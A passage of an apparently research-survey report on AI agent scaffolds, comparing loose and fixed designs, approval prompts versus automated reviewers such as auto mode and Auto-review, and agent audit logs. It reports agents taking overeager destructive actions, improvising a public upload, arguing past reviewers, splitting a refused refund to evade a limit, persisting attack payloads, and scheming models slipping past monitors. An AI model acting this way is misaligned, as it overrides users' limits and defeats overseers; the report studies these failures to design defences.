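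One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone. An approval for customer data should not have covered medical data. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before saving it and having a model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this.

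A check also has to cover the route by which changes enter. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself. Its security scanner blocked only one attack on the route the agent uses for its own updates, and all 40 payloads persisted. Attackers may not need access to the agent, since Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contaminated benchmarks can leave lasting flaws in coding agents that modify themselves.

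Rollback works best when someone notices a flaw quickly. If Hope had saved an unsafe tool in March and its operator had discovered it in August, restoring the March version would have erased hundreds of later commits. The operator could instead remove the tool and keep the rest, but would have to find every later change, prompt and note that depended on it. The commit history would help find the dependent code, but would be less useful for finding a note that the agent had written because the faulty tool seemed to work.

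## Does a looser scaffold get more done?

If agents do little better in a loose scaffold, the safety question is easy, because developers can keep their restrictions and lose almost nothing. But if agents do much better, each restriction means they get less done. In the refund case, the loss is the number of customers who wait for staff because the agent lacked a tool. Most of the teams described earlier that had deployed agents preferred fixed workflows and accepted some loss of capability, but we can't tell from that preference how large the loss is. To measure it, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only the scaffold.

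### Same model, different scaffold

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and building software. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. Switching scaffolds while keeping the same model changed the pass rate by at most eight percentage points, and even that gap was at the edge of what chance could produce with only 50 tasks. The paper's counts of solved tasks differ from its pass rates by one or two tasks in four of the six combinations, which is enough to widen the eight-point gap to ten.

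The difference in token use looked far larger. The OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per task solved as the Goose scaffold. However, Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a scaffold that resends the conversation every turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain much of the gap.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested seven scaffolds and found a gap in token use far smaller than 40-fold. Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode used 331,000. The main comparison paired the scaffolds with ten models on 274 work tasks involving files, databases and code. Software scored the finished work, giving partial credit for each completed part and zero if the agent had tampered with protected data or taken a prohibited action.

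For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For the tenth, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, partly because the Goose scaffold has no tool for reading text files, so models have to use the shell. Qwen kept calling a `read` tool that didn't exist, while other models switched to the shell. The choice of scaffold generally affected weaker models more, and no scaffold was best for every model. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

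Other estimates of the scaffold's effect range from almost nothing to 27.4 points. Ouroboros roughly matched Codex when both used the same model, while *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites the 27.4-point difference from a coding benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a difference of 8.5 to 13 points, more than it found from changing the model. These estimates depend on which scaffolds the researchers include, since one bad scaffold can widen the gap considerably.

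These figures show that scaffolds matter, but they provide little evidence about looseness, because all seven scaffolds in Harness-Bench let the model choose its own steps. The scaffolds differ in their prompts, their tools and how they shorten long conversations. A small scaffold isn't necessarily a good one. Nanobot, whose developers call it "ultra-lightweight", had the lowest average score and the highest cost. In some runs it removed the results of tool calls before they reached the model.

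*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing looseness by comparing OpenCode with the shell-only mini-SWE-agent. On software repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, and it was 0.6 with the strongest DeepSeek model. This is the pattern we would expect if the bitter-lesson argument is right, since a better model should need less help.

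But the pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the strongest models consistently did better in the fuller scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 42.9 with the shell alone and 51.7 in OpenCode. A model may need to be quite capable to benefit from the extra structure on long, open-ended work.

### One company removed tools and another added checks

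Two engineering reports appear to give opposite advice. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries in SQL. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu describes how Vercel removed 16 of the agent's 17 specialised tools, including one that worked out how to join tables and another that checked syntax. Vercel kept the tool that runs SQL and added a shell so the agent could search the files defining the company's data. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time per question fell from 275 seconds to 77.

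The test had five questions, so the gain in accuracy was one question. The gain in speed is more convincing, because the new agent was still about two and a half times as fast when the question that had taken the old agent 724 seconds is excluded. Vercel could run a much better test with its ordinary traffic, which AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building* puts at over 1,200 requests a day.

LangChain, which sells software for building and tracing agents, improved its coding agent mainly by adding structure. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The most common failure had been that the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped.

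The engineers therefore told the agent to plan, build, test and fix. They also added code that intercepted the agent when it tried to finish and reminded it to check its work against the task. Other additions gave it a map of the available files and software, warned it when time was short, and suggested a new approach after it edited the same file many times.

Trivedy doesn't report the effect of each addition. The amount of reasoning also affected the score, which was 63.6% on the second-highest setting but 53.9% when the agent used the highest setting throughout, because it ran out of time. The engineers found their improvements by studying failures on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, so part of that gain may not carry over to other tasks. Trivedy warns about this but gives no result on a separate set of tasks.

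Both reports can be true because the companies changed different things. Vercel removed tools that selected and summarised information the model could read for itself. LangChain supplied information and reminders that the model didn't seek out. Vercel's files were also clearly written and well organised, and Qu warns that a shell won't make up for messy, undocumented data.

Neither company used code to enforce a fixed order of steps, and neither report is about removing restraints. Vercel runs d0's shell in a sandbox and gives the agent only a read-only view of its data warehouse.

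### Fewer tools or wider reach

Vercel shortened its tool list and gave the agent a shell at the same time, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of either change. GitHub offers a better test of a shorter list. It cut the default tools in its coding assistant from 40 to 13 and added software that picks out relevant tools. Success on two coding benchmarks rose by two to five points. The selection software may explain some of that gain, but a shorter list plausibly helps a model choose. A shorter list doesn't make a scaffold looser, though, unless one of the remaining tools can do almost anything.

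*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested what a shell adds by giving two models five different sets of tools for office work. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 174 tasks in a simulated software company and the other with 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. In one of the five designs, which the table calls a restricted interpreter, the model could write programs, but those programs could act only through the predefined tools. The table gives average scores in percent.

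| What the agent could use | Simulated company, Opus 4.8 | Simulated company, GPT-5.5 | Professional tasks, Opus 4.8 | Professional tasks, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Restricted interpreter | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and predefined tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and saved self-written tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

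In the simulated company, the shell added 22 to 25 points over predefined tools, and the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 solved completely rose from 24% to 51%. The shell added five to seven points on the professional tasks. Adding the predefined tools back alongside the shell made no detectable difference, so the length of the tool list had little to do with the gain.

The shell's main advantage seems to be that it could do things the predefined tools couldn't. For instance, some of the simulated company's tasks involve coding, which is hard for an agent that can't run commands. The ability to write programs doesn't explain much of the shell's advantage, because the restricted interpreter usually did no better than ordinary tool calls. But the interpreter may have been unusually awkward to use. In the simulated company, only 65% of its calls succeeded, compared with 92% for the shell.

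Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found a larger gap and a clearer cause. They tested four models on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with a terminal succeeded on 73% to 79% of tasks, compared with 33% to 39% for agents with predefined tools. In one task, an agent with dozens of predefined tools had to order an iPad through the ServiceNow platform. It found the right item in the catalogue, but none of its tools could place an order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

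A third group of agents, working through a web browser, succeeded on 69% to 80% of tasks, usually at higher cost. They had no shell but could use the same buttons and forms as an employee, so the missing actions seem to have mattered more than the lack of a shell.

Results from the platform ERPNext support this explanation. Its seven predefined tools could create, read, change or delete almost any kind of record. The terminal's advantage there was 7 to 12 points, compared with about 60 on ServiceNow, which had 83 narrower tools. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, used publicly available tool sets without adding to them, so a company that wrote the missing tools could presumably recover much of the difference.

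Broad tools weaken the restraint, however. A tool that can change any record could edit a customer's bank details as easily as her postal address, so the organisation would need rules about which records and fields the agent may change. Much of the capability in these studies came from wider authority, which a registry is meant to limit.

A general interpreter isn't always better, even for capability. A month after Vercel's report, *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) described a test, run with Vercel's help, in which agents answered questions about a collection of software bug reports and proposed fixes. An agent that queried a database in SQL got every answer right. Agents with only simple tools for searching and reading files got 63% right, and one that searched files with a shell got 52.7%.

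Slow commands and five faulty questions caused some of the shell's failures, and the gap narrowed after the engineers fixed them. dbt, which sells a layer of approved definitions for business data, reports a similar advantage for constrained models. On questions the layer covered, models using it were right at least 87% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% when they wrote their own SQL. Neither result is surprising, because developers who know what people will ask can build a tool that answers it well.

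### Tools that the agent writes

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether an agent benefits from writing tools during a task. It adds instructions to mini-SWE-agent's opening prompt for creating a tool, which is a script the agent can run. It also adds a short message after every step that prompts the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent might write an editor that warns it when a replacement fails, or a program that displays an unusual file format. These tools do not carry over to the next task.

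In November 2025, Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 43.6% for a scaffold with handmade tools. The more useful comparison is with plain mini-SWE-agent on the same model, which Live-SWE-agent beat by 3.2 to 4.8 points across four models on all 500 Verified repairs.

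A test on 50 of those repairs found that the success rate rose from 62% to 76%, but a sample this small can exaggerate a gain. The new tools may not have caused the gain, either. When the researchers kept the instructions for writing tools but removed the reminder after each step, the agent wrote almost as many tools (2.9 per task instead of 3.3) but solved only 64% of the tasks. The reminder may have helped by making the agent stop and think, whatever it then wrote. The researchers could have checked this with a reminder that didn't mention tools. The weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop.

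The advantage may have since disappeared. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* lists April 2026 results with Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.2% for plain mini-SWE-agent and 74.6% for Live-SWE-agent. Wizwand collects scores from elsewhere, so the test conditions may have differed. Newer scores on SWE-bench Pro are also well above Live-SWE-agent's. The software vendor Morph reports that, by September 2026, several models had passed 60% and mini-SWE-agent runs held the top three places on the leaderboard that Scale AI runs under standard conditions.

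Newer models may write tools without being reminded to. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that had a folder to work in while it operated a computer. The agent saved at least one script in 85% of tasks and used about a quarter of its 776 scripts more than once. An agent with a shell can always write scripts, so any comparison "without tool-writing" only removes the encouragement to write them.

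In the study by Mak and colleagues, agents that kept their tools for later tasks did not score measurably better than with the shell alone, even though they wrote between 10 and 32 tools in each series of tasks and reused many of them. This suggests that a developer could delete saved tools after each task with little loss in performance, which would help oversight. Reuse might help more at companies with thousands of nearly identical cases than it did on these benchmarks.

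### Gains from checking

Some of the best-supported gains come from structure that makes agents check their work. Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with two strong models. The biggest gain came from specialised helper agents that studied the original program, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission. They added 5.9 points with one model and 4.5 with the other. Four tools for finding, reading and editing files added 4.6 and 3.5 points, even though the agent already had a shell.

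More structure didn't always help. Helper agents with general roles, such as architect or tester, lowered scores. So did shortening the conversation to save tokens, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. The checkers that helped were designed for ProgramBench, so a company would have to design checkers for its own work.

Goyal's test also showed a benefit from checking answers. The most reliable agent had both SQL and a shell, and it used the shell to compare its database answers with the original files. This took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. The shell was useful as a second source of evidence, although it had been a poor way to find the answers.

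LangChain's agent tended not to test its own work, so the engineers had to add a step that interrupted it and made it check. People still often credit such gains to "loosening", because a loosely scaffolded agent can choose to test its work. Such a compulsory check takes little useful freedom away from the agent, but it covers only whether the work is finished and correct, not whether the agent had permission to do it.

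### The missing enterprise comparison

The enterprise studies leave out fixed workflows, so they can't show what is lost by choosing one. Their main results cover success and cost, not how often an agent changed something it shouldn't have. They also combine two changes, because the shell gave the agent a more flexible way to act and also let it do things the predefined tools didn't allow.

A company could separate the two by replaying its past cases on a copy of its systems. For refunds, it would use one model throughout and have the payment service enforce the same $100 limit and the same permissions in every design:

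- a fixed workflow that sends unfamiliar cases to staff;
- a registry of narrow tools;
- the same registry with a restricted interpreter;
- a shell;
- a shell with a folder for saved tools.

Each design should run both with and without a compulsory final check. Rombaut points out that the parts of a scaffold depend on one another, so a check that helps the shell might add nothing to the workflow. The company would count correct refunds, wrong refunds, unauthorised changes and cases left for staff. If about 70% of cases succeed, it would need roughly 1,300 cases per design to reliably detect a five-point difference in success rate, or fewer if every design handles the same cases.

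The developers should build the workflow and the registry from older cases and test them on newer ones, because a tool list written by people who have seen the test cases will have no gaps. They could then add the missing tools and test again on the next month's cases. If the shell's advantage disappeared after a few rounds, the registry's drawback would mostly be the work of maintaining it. If new gaps kept appearing as fast as developers closed them, there would always be some customers waiting for staff.

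## Do approval prompts and automated reviewers stop harmful actions?

A person or an automated reviewer has to check any agent's riskier actions before they run. Constrained designs usually rely on a person. The refund workflow sends unusual cases to staff, and Malik's agent needs human approval before it changes a network. Developers of open-ended agents increasingly use an automated reviewer instead, because an agent that runs hundreds of commands would otherwise keep stopping to ask for permission.

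People who favour human approval can argue that a person knows what is at stake and can be held responsible for the decision. But Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor, which have all built automated reviewers, say that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. This is usually called approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of approval prompts and automated review. The company was making auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, the default for most customers, so it had an interest in the result. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if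 the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Perhaps they found shell commands hard to read, or trusted the agent from the beginning. If so, showing people fewer prompts would help less than it would if fatigue were the only problem.

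The setting makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone who could lose her own database has more reason to read a prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous and probably didn't fit the task, which should have made them easier to recognise than a harmful step that follows from the user's own request.

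The study is also about programmers who have to interrupt their work to approve a command. A staff member who receives a few refund cases a day, with the customer's payments attached, has a different job, so the result is stronger evidence against requiring approval for every shell command than against occasional referrals in a fixed workflow.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged auto mode sessions was 2.4%, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

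However, users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. Many also had the broad allow rules described earlier, so in some manual sessions the harmful command may have run without anyone seeing it.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then have about six seriously harmful sessions and auto mode about seven, even though auto mode had the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It could settle the question by randomly assigning the mode to users who agreed to take part.

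### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers:

1. The scaffold allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and applies the user's own permission rules.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, which is a model that decides whether to block the action.

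The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons about the case before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

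The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The scaffold removes the agent's own prose, because an agent may write a persuasive excuse to finish its task, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, so that a prompt injection in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions. When the engineers gave the classifier only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

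This design leaves the classifier with less evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

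### What auto mode misses

The March tests included 52 overeager actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history.

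According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's approval now has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Before a command that could discard unsaved work can run, the scaffold checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

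Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and that Anthropic had never seen. But Anthropic gave no new figure in August for real overeager actions, which are closest to what users face.

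Independent tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode in April with 128 requests written to have a clear aim but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions that followed. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier didn't review. Agents often turned to these edits when the command they expected to use wasn't available. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

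Ji and colleagues note that this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their test also predates most of the improvements. But the gap for project edits remains, except for writes to certain protected files.

A second weakness is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. It might remove only the old build files in one project, but the source code and the whole project history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

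To test this, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which takes a snapshot and then runs each command in a sandbox. A model reads a report of what changed, and if the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm to 6.9%, while blocking only 2% of the harmless versions. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

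Neither the agent nor the reviewing model in these tests came from Anthropic, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it. But both stayed the same when Caper replaced the classifier, so the comparison is good evidence that seeing a command's effects helps. The method has limits. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run. A program could also run harmlessly in the trial and do its damage later.

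Cursor's reviewer gets some of this evidence by opening files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, so these figures show that it is convenient but not that it is safe. Reading files may also make a reviewer too suspicious. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict each command's effects from the files it used, only 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the model blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks.

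### Review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and its automated reviewer, Auto-review, checks only requests to go beyond it, such as connecting to a website or editing a file outside the project. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

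Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. The reviewer therefore has more information, but it is also more exposed to misleading explanations and prompt injections. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

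Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous cases it catches. Recall was 90.3% for synthetic overeager actions. For prompt injections, it was 99.3% in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions. They say most of the extra misses weren't serious. On the hard part of a test called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions.

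OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. OpenAI recommends other methods against scheming, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier ignores the agent's explanations, so it might stop a scheming model whose action broke a rule, but it too would allow an action that looked harmless.

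A prompt injection test suggests that Auto-review helps. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, attacked GPT-5.6 Sol through a web browser. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the low rate was mostly due to the models themselves. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

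Some real accidents are consistent with this. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, he said, the user had turned off both the sandbox and Auto-review, and the agent deleted the home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. The account doesn't include how many people used the agent with and without these protections, so we can't tell from it how much the protections reduced the risk.

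### Of 100 dangerous actions, how many run?

The table applies the rates from these tests to 100 dangerous actions. Only the tester study's rows use the same commands, so the other rows show how much the result depends on the kind of danger.

| Arrangement | Source of the rate | Actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None needed | 100 |
| A person | Tester study, average | 86 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | Tester study | 95 |
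| Auto mode | Tester study | 11 |
| Auto mode and a person, both of whom must approve | Tester study | 10 |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions, March | 17 |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests, April | 81 |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions that reach the reviewer | 10 |

In the April test, 81 of the 100 actions went through. If these included every unsafe project edit, about 36 skipped the classifier, which then allowed 45 of the 64 it checked. A more accurate classifier would have stopped only some of those 45, because the other 36 never reached it.

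Auto-review's figure also needs adjusting for actions that never reach the reviewer. If 30 of the 100 happen inside the sandbox, they all run without review. The reviewer stops about 63 of the other 70, so about 37 run in total. The sandbox limits the damage from the first 30, but they could still ruin files in the project.

If a person checked every action the classifier blocked, most of the blocks might be false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode at its March rates would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A person who found that five in six blocks were mistakes might soon start approving every blocked action. All three companies avoid most of this problem by sending blocks back to the agent first.

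### How much review a workflow needs

Approval prompts rely on people to stop harmful actions, but many companies also need people to correct ordinary mistakes. In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues estimated how much of this review one kind of work would need. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Verdicts below a set confidence level would go to a clinician.

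The reliability of the whole arrangement is the average of two success rates, weighted by how many cases each handles:

reliability = (share accepted × agent's accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × clinician's accuracy)

With Claude Sonnet 5, clinicians would review 29.6% of cases. The agent was right on about 84% of the rest. The researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, so overall reliability would be about 86%.

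They chose each system's confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was 76%, which still allows almost one in four verdicts to be wrong, and a system qualified only if they could be 95% confident that it reached the target. Fourteen systems qualified while sending between 21% and 68% of cases to a clinician. Another qualified only by sending every case, and one didn't qualify.

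An agent's accuracy alone didn't determine how much review it needed. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were each right on about 73% of the development cases, but clinicians had to review more of GPT-5.4's cases (39.2%) because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. A company can review far fewer cases when an agent's confidence reliably predicts its errors.

At an accuracy target of 85%, every system needed clinicians to review more than 90% of cases. This is weak evidence about the agents, because Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin of five percentage points when they chose the confidence level, so an 85% target required an estimated 90%. They had assumed that clinicians were exactly 90% accurate, and no agent was that accurate on the cases it kept, so almost every case had to go to a clinician.

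The results also depend on the clinicians' 90% accuracy, which was assumed rather than measured. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if clinicians were right on 68% of the cases they reviewed, but GPT-5.6 Luna's would qualify only if they were right on at least 89%. A clinician who always agreed with the agent would correct none of its errors, however many cases she reviewed.

### Plans and single commands

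People are more likely to object when they can easily judge what they're asked to approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Most single actions are harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But plans are also easier to judge, because they are usually in ordinary language and users can compare them with what they wanted.

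This suggests that human review should focus on the plan more than on each command. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. Anthropic could test whether reviewing plans helps people catch dangers by repeating its tester study with the dangerous step in a plan instead of an approval prompt.

A plan also can't include steps the agent improvises later. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, which no reviewer of the original plan could have foreseen. When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they can already choose to have auto mode review the steps.

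A condition that a user sets in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", may not last through a long session. The classifier enforces the condition by rereading the conversation, but the scaffold may drop the message that states it when shortening the session. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a deny rule if they need a firm guarantee. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

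In the refund case, the payments team could read the agent's plan for clearing a backlog of duplicate charges. Someone might notice that the plan would also refund customers who had deliberately bought two licences. An automated reviewer could then check the agent's commands, while staff approved or rejected each refund over $100 after looking at the customer's payments.

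## Can anyone reconstruct what the agent did?

Some harmful actions will get past both people and automated reviewers. If the payments team hears about a wrong refund a week later, it has to work out what happened from whatever records the agent and its scaffold left. The agent is auditable if the team can do this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same test during a run as well as afterwards.

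In practice, this involves four questions:

1. Is the record complete?
2. Can a reviewer tie each action to a version of the agent and to someone's instruction?
3. Can anyone repeat the run?
4. Can a person understand the record in the time available?

### What a complete record contains

A log can list every action and still omit the details needed to tell whether the agent kept a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data it returned. Similarly, a log that has an entry for every refund but no amounts can't establish that each refund stayed within $100.

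The log also needs to include failed actions. Suppose the agent requests a $400 refund, the tool refuses, and the agent then makes four refunds of $100. A log of only successful calls would show four permitted refunds but omit the refused request that makes them look like a way around the limit.

Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send out private data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To find the cause, a reviewer would also need the text the tool returned.

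An action is hard to trace to an instruction when several people or systems come between them. In the earlier example, the finance department ran the support agent's script in a nightly job. The payment service would log the finance account as the source of each refund, with no link to the agent that wrote the script or the complaint that prompted it. Nian and colleagues call this a broken responsibility chain.

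An agent with a shell may also be able to edit its own log. The strongest protection that Nian and colleagues describe is a digital signature on the entries, which lets an outsider detect later changes. In tests they cite, a gate that checks each tool call and signs a record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so this delay is a poor reason to go without signatures.

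### One refund, three traces

Suppose both $40 charges are on the customer's one account. In the fixed workflow, the trace might look like this:

```
label_message     -> duplicate charge
find_duplicates   -> payments 7731 and 7732
check_limit       -> $40, under $100
issue_refund      -> payment 7732 refunded
send_reply        -> sent
```

An engineer wrote each of these steps, so a reviewer can look up the rule behind any line. With a tool registry, the trace consists of typed calls, which are calls with named inputs:

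```
search_customers(name="Ana Ruiz")            -> C-204
list_payments(customer="C-204")              -> 7731, 7732
refund_payment(payment=7732, amount=40)      -> refunded
send_reply(customer="C-204", text="...")     -> sent
```

The reviewer can see what the agent looked up and which payment it refunded, and software can search thousands of traces for refunds over $50. But the calls don't show whether the agent considered that the customer might have bought two licences. Any explanation the agent wrote is also model output, and may not match what led to the choice.

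In the loosest version, once the agent has saved its script, the trace might be the single line described earlier:

```
python fix_duplicate.py C-204                -> done
```

Here the reviewer has to find the version of the script that ran, read it, and work out what it would have done with this customer's payments. She should then compare her answer with the payment service's log, because the script would print "done" no matter which payment it refunded.

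A saved tool therefore needs a history of its own. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a system, VibeTrace, in which a coding agent keeps reusable skills. The agent can create, revise, merge or remove a skill, and each change carries a link to the trace and the user feedback behind it. A similar history for the refund script might look like this:

| Version | Change | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
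| 1 | Created: match amount, card and date | Complaint 1182 |
| 2 | Revised: skip customers who ordered two licences | Complaint 1240 |
| 3 | Revised: refund every recent payment | Complaint 1307 |

Version 3 would lead the reviewer to complaint 1307, where she might find a prompt injection. But the history helps only if the trace records which version ran, for instance with a fingerprint of the file. An agent that submits changes to its scaffold for review, as Ouroboros does, leaves a comparable history of those changes.

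Logging designed for typed calls can also miss what scripts do. Thupakula (2026) points out in *Before the First Edit?* that a rule that watches an agent's editing tool may miss a Python script that changes the same file.

### Repeating the run

A saved script's run is easier to repeat than the registry agent's. Given the same payments, the script will find the same duplicate, while the agent may choose different calls next time. Malik put the reproducibility of agent-led runs at about 50%. The fixed workflow falls between them, since its matching code is repeatable but the model might label the message differently.

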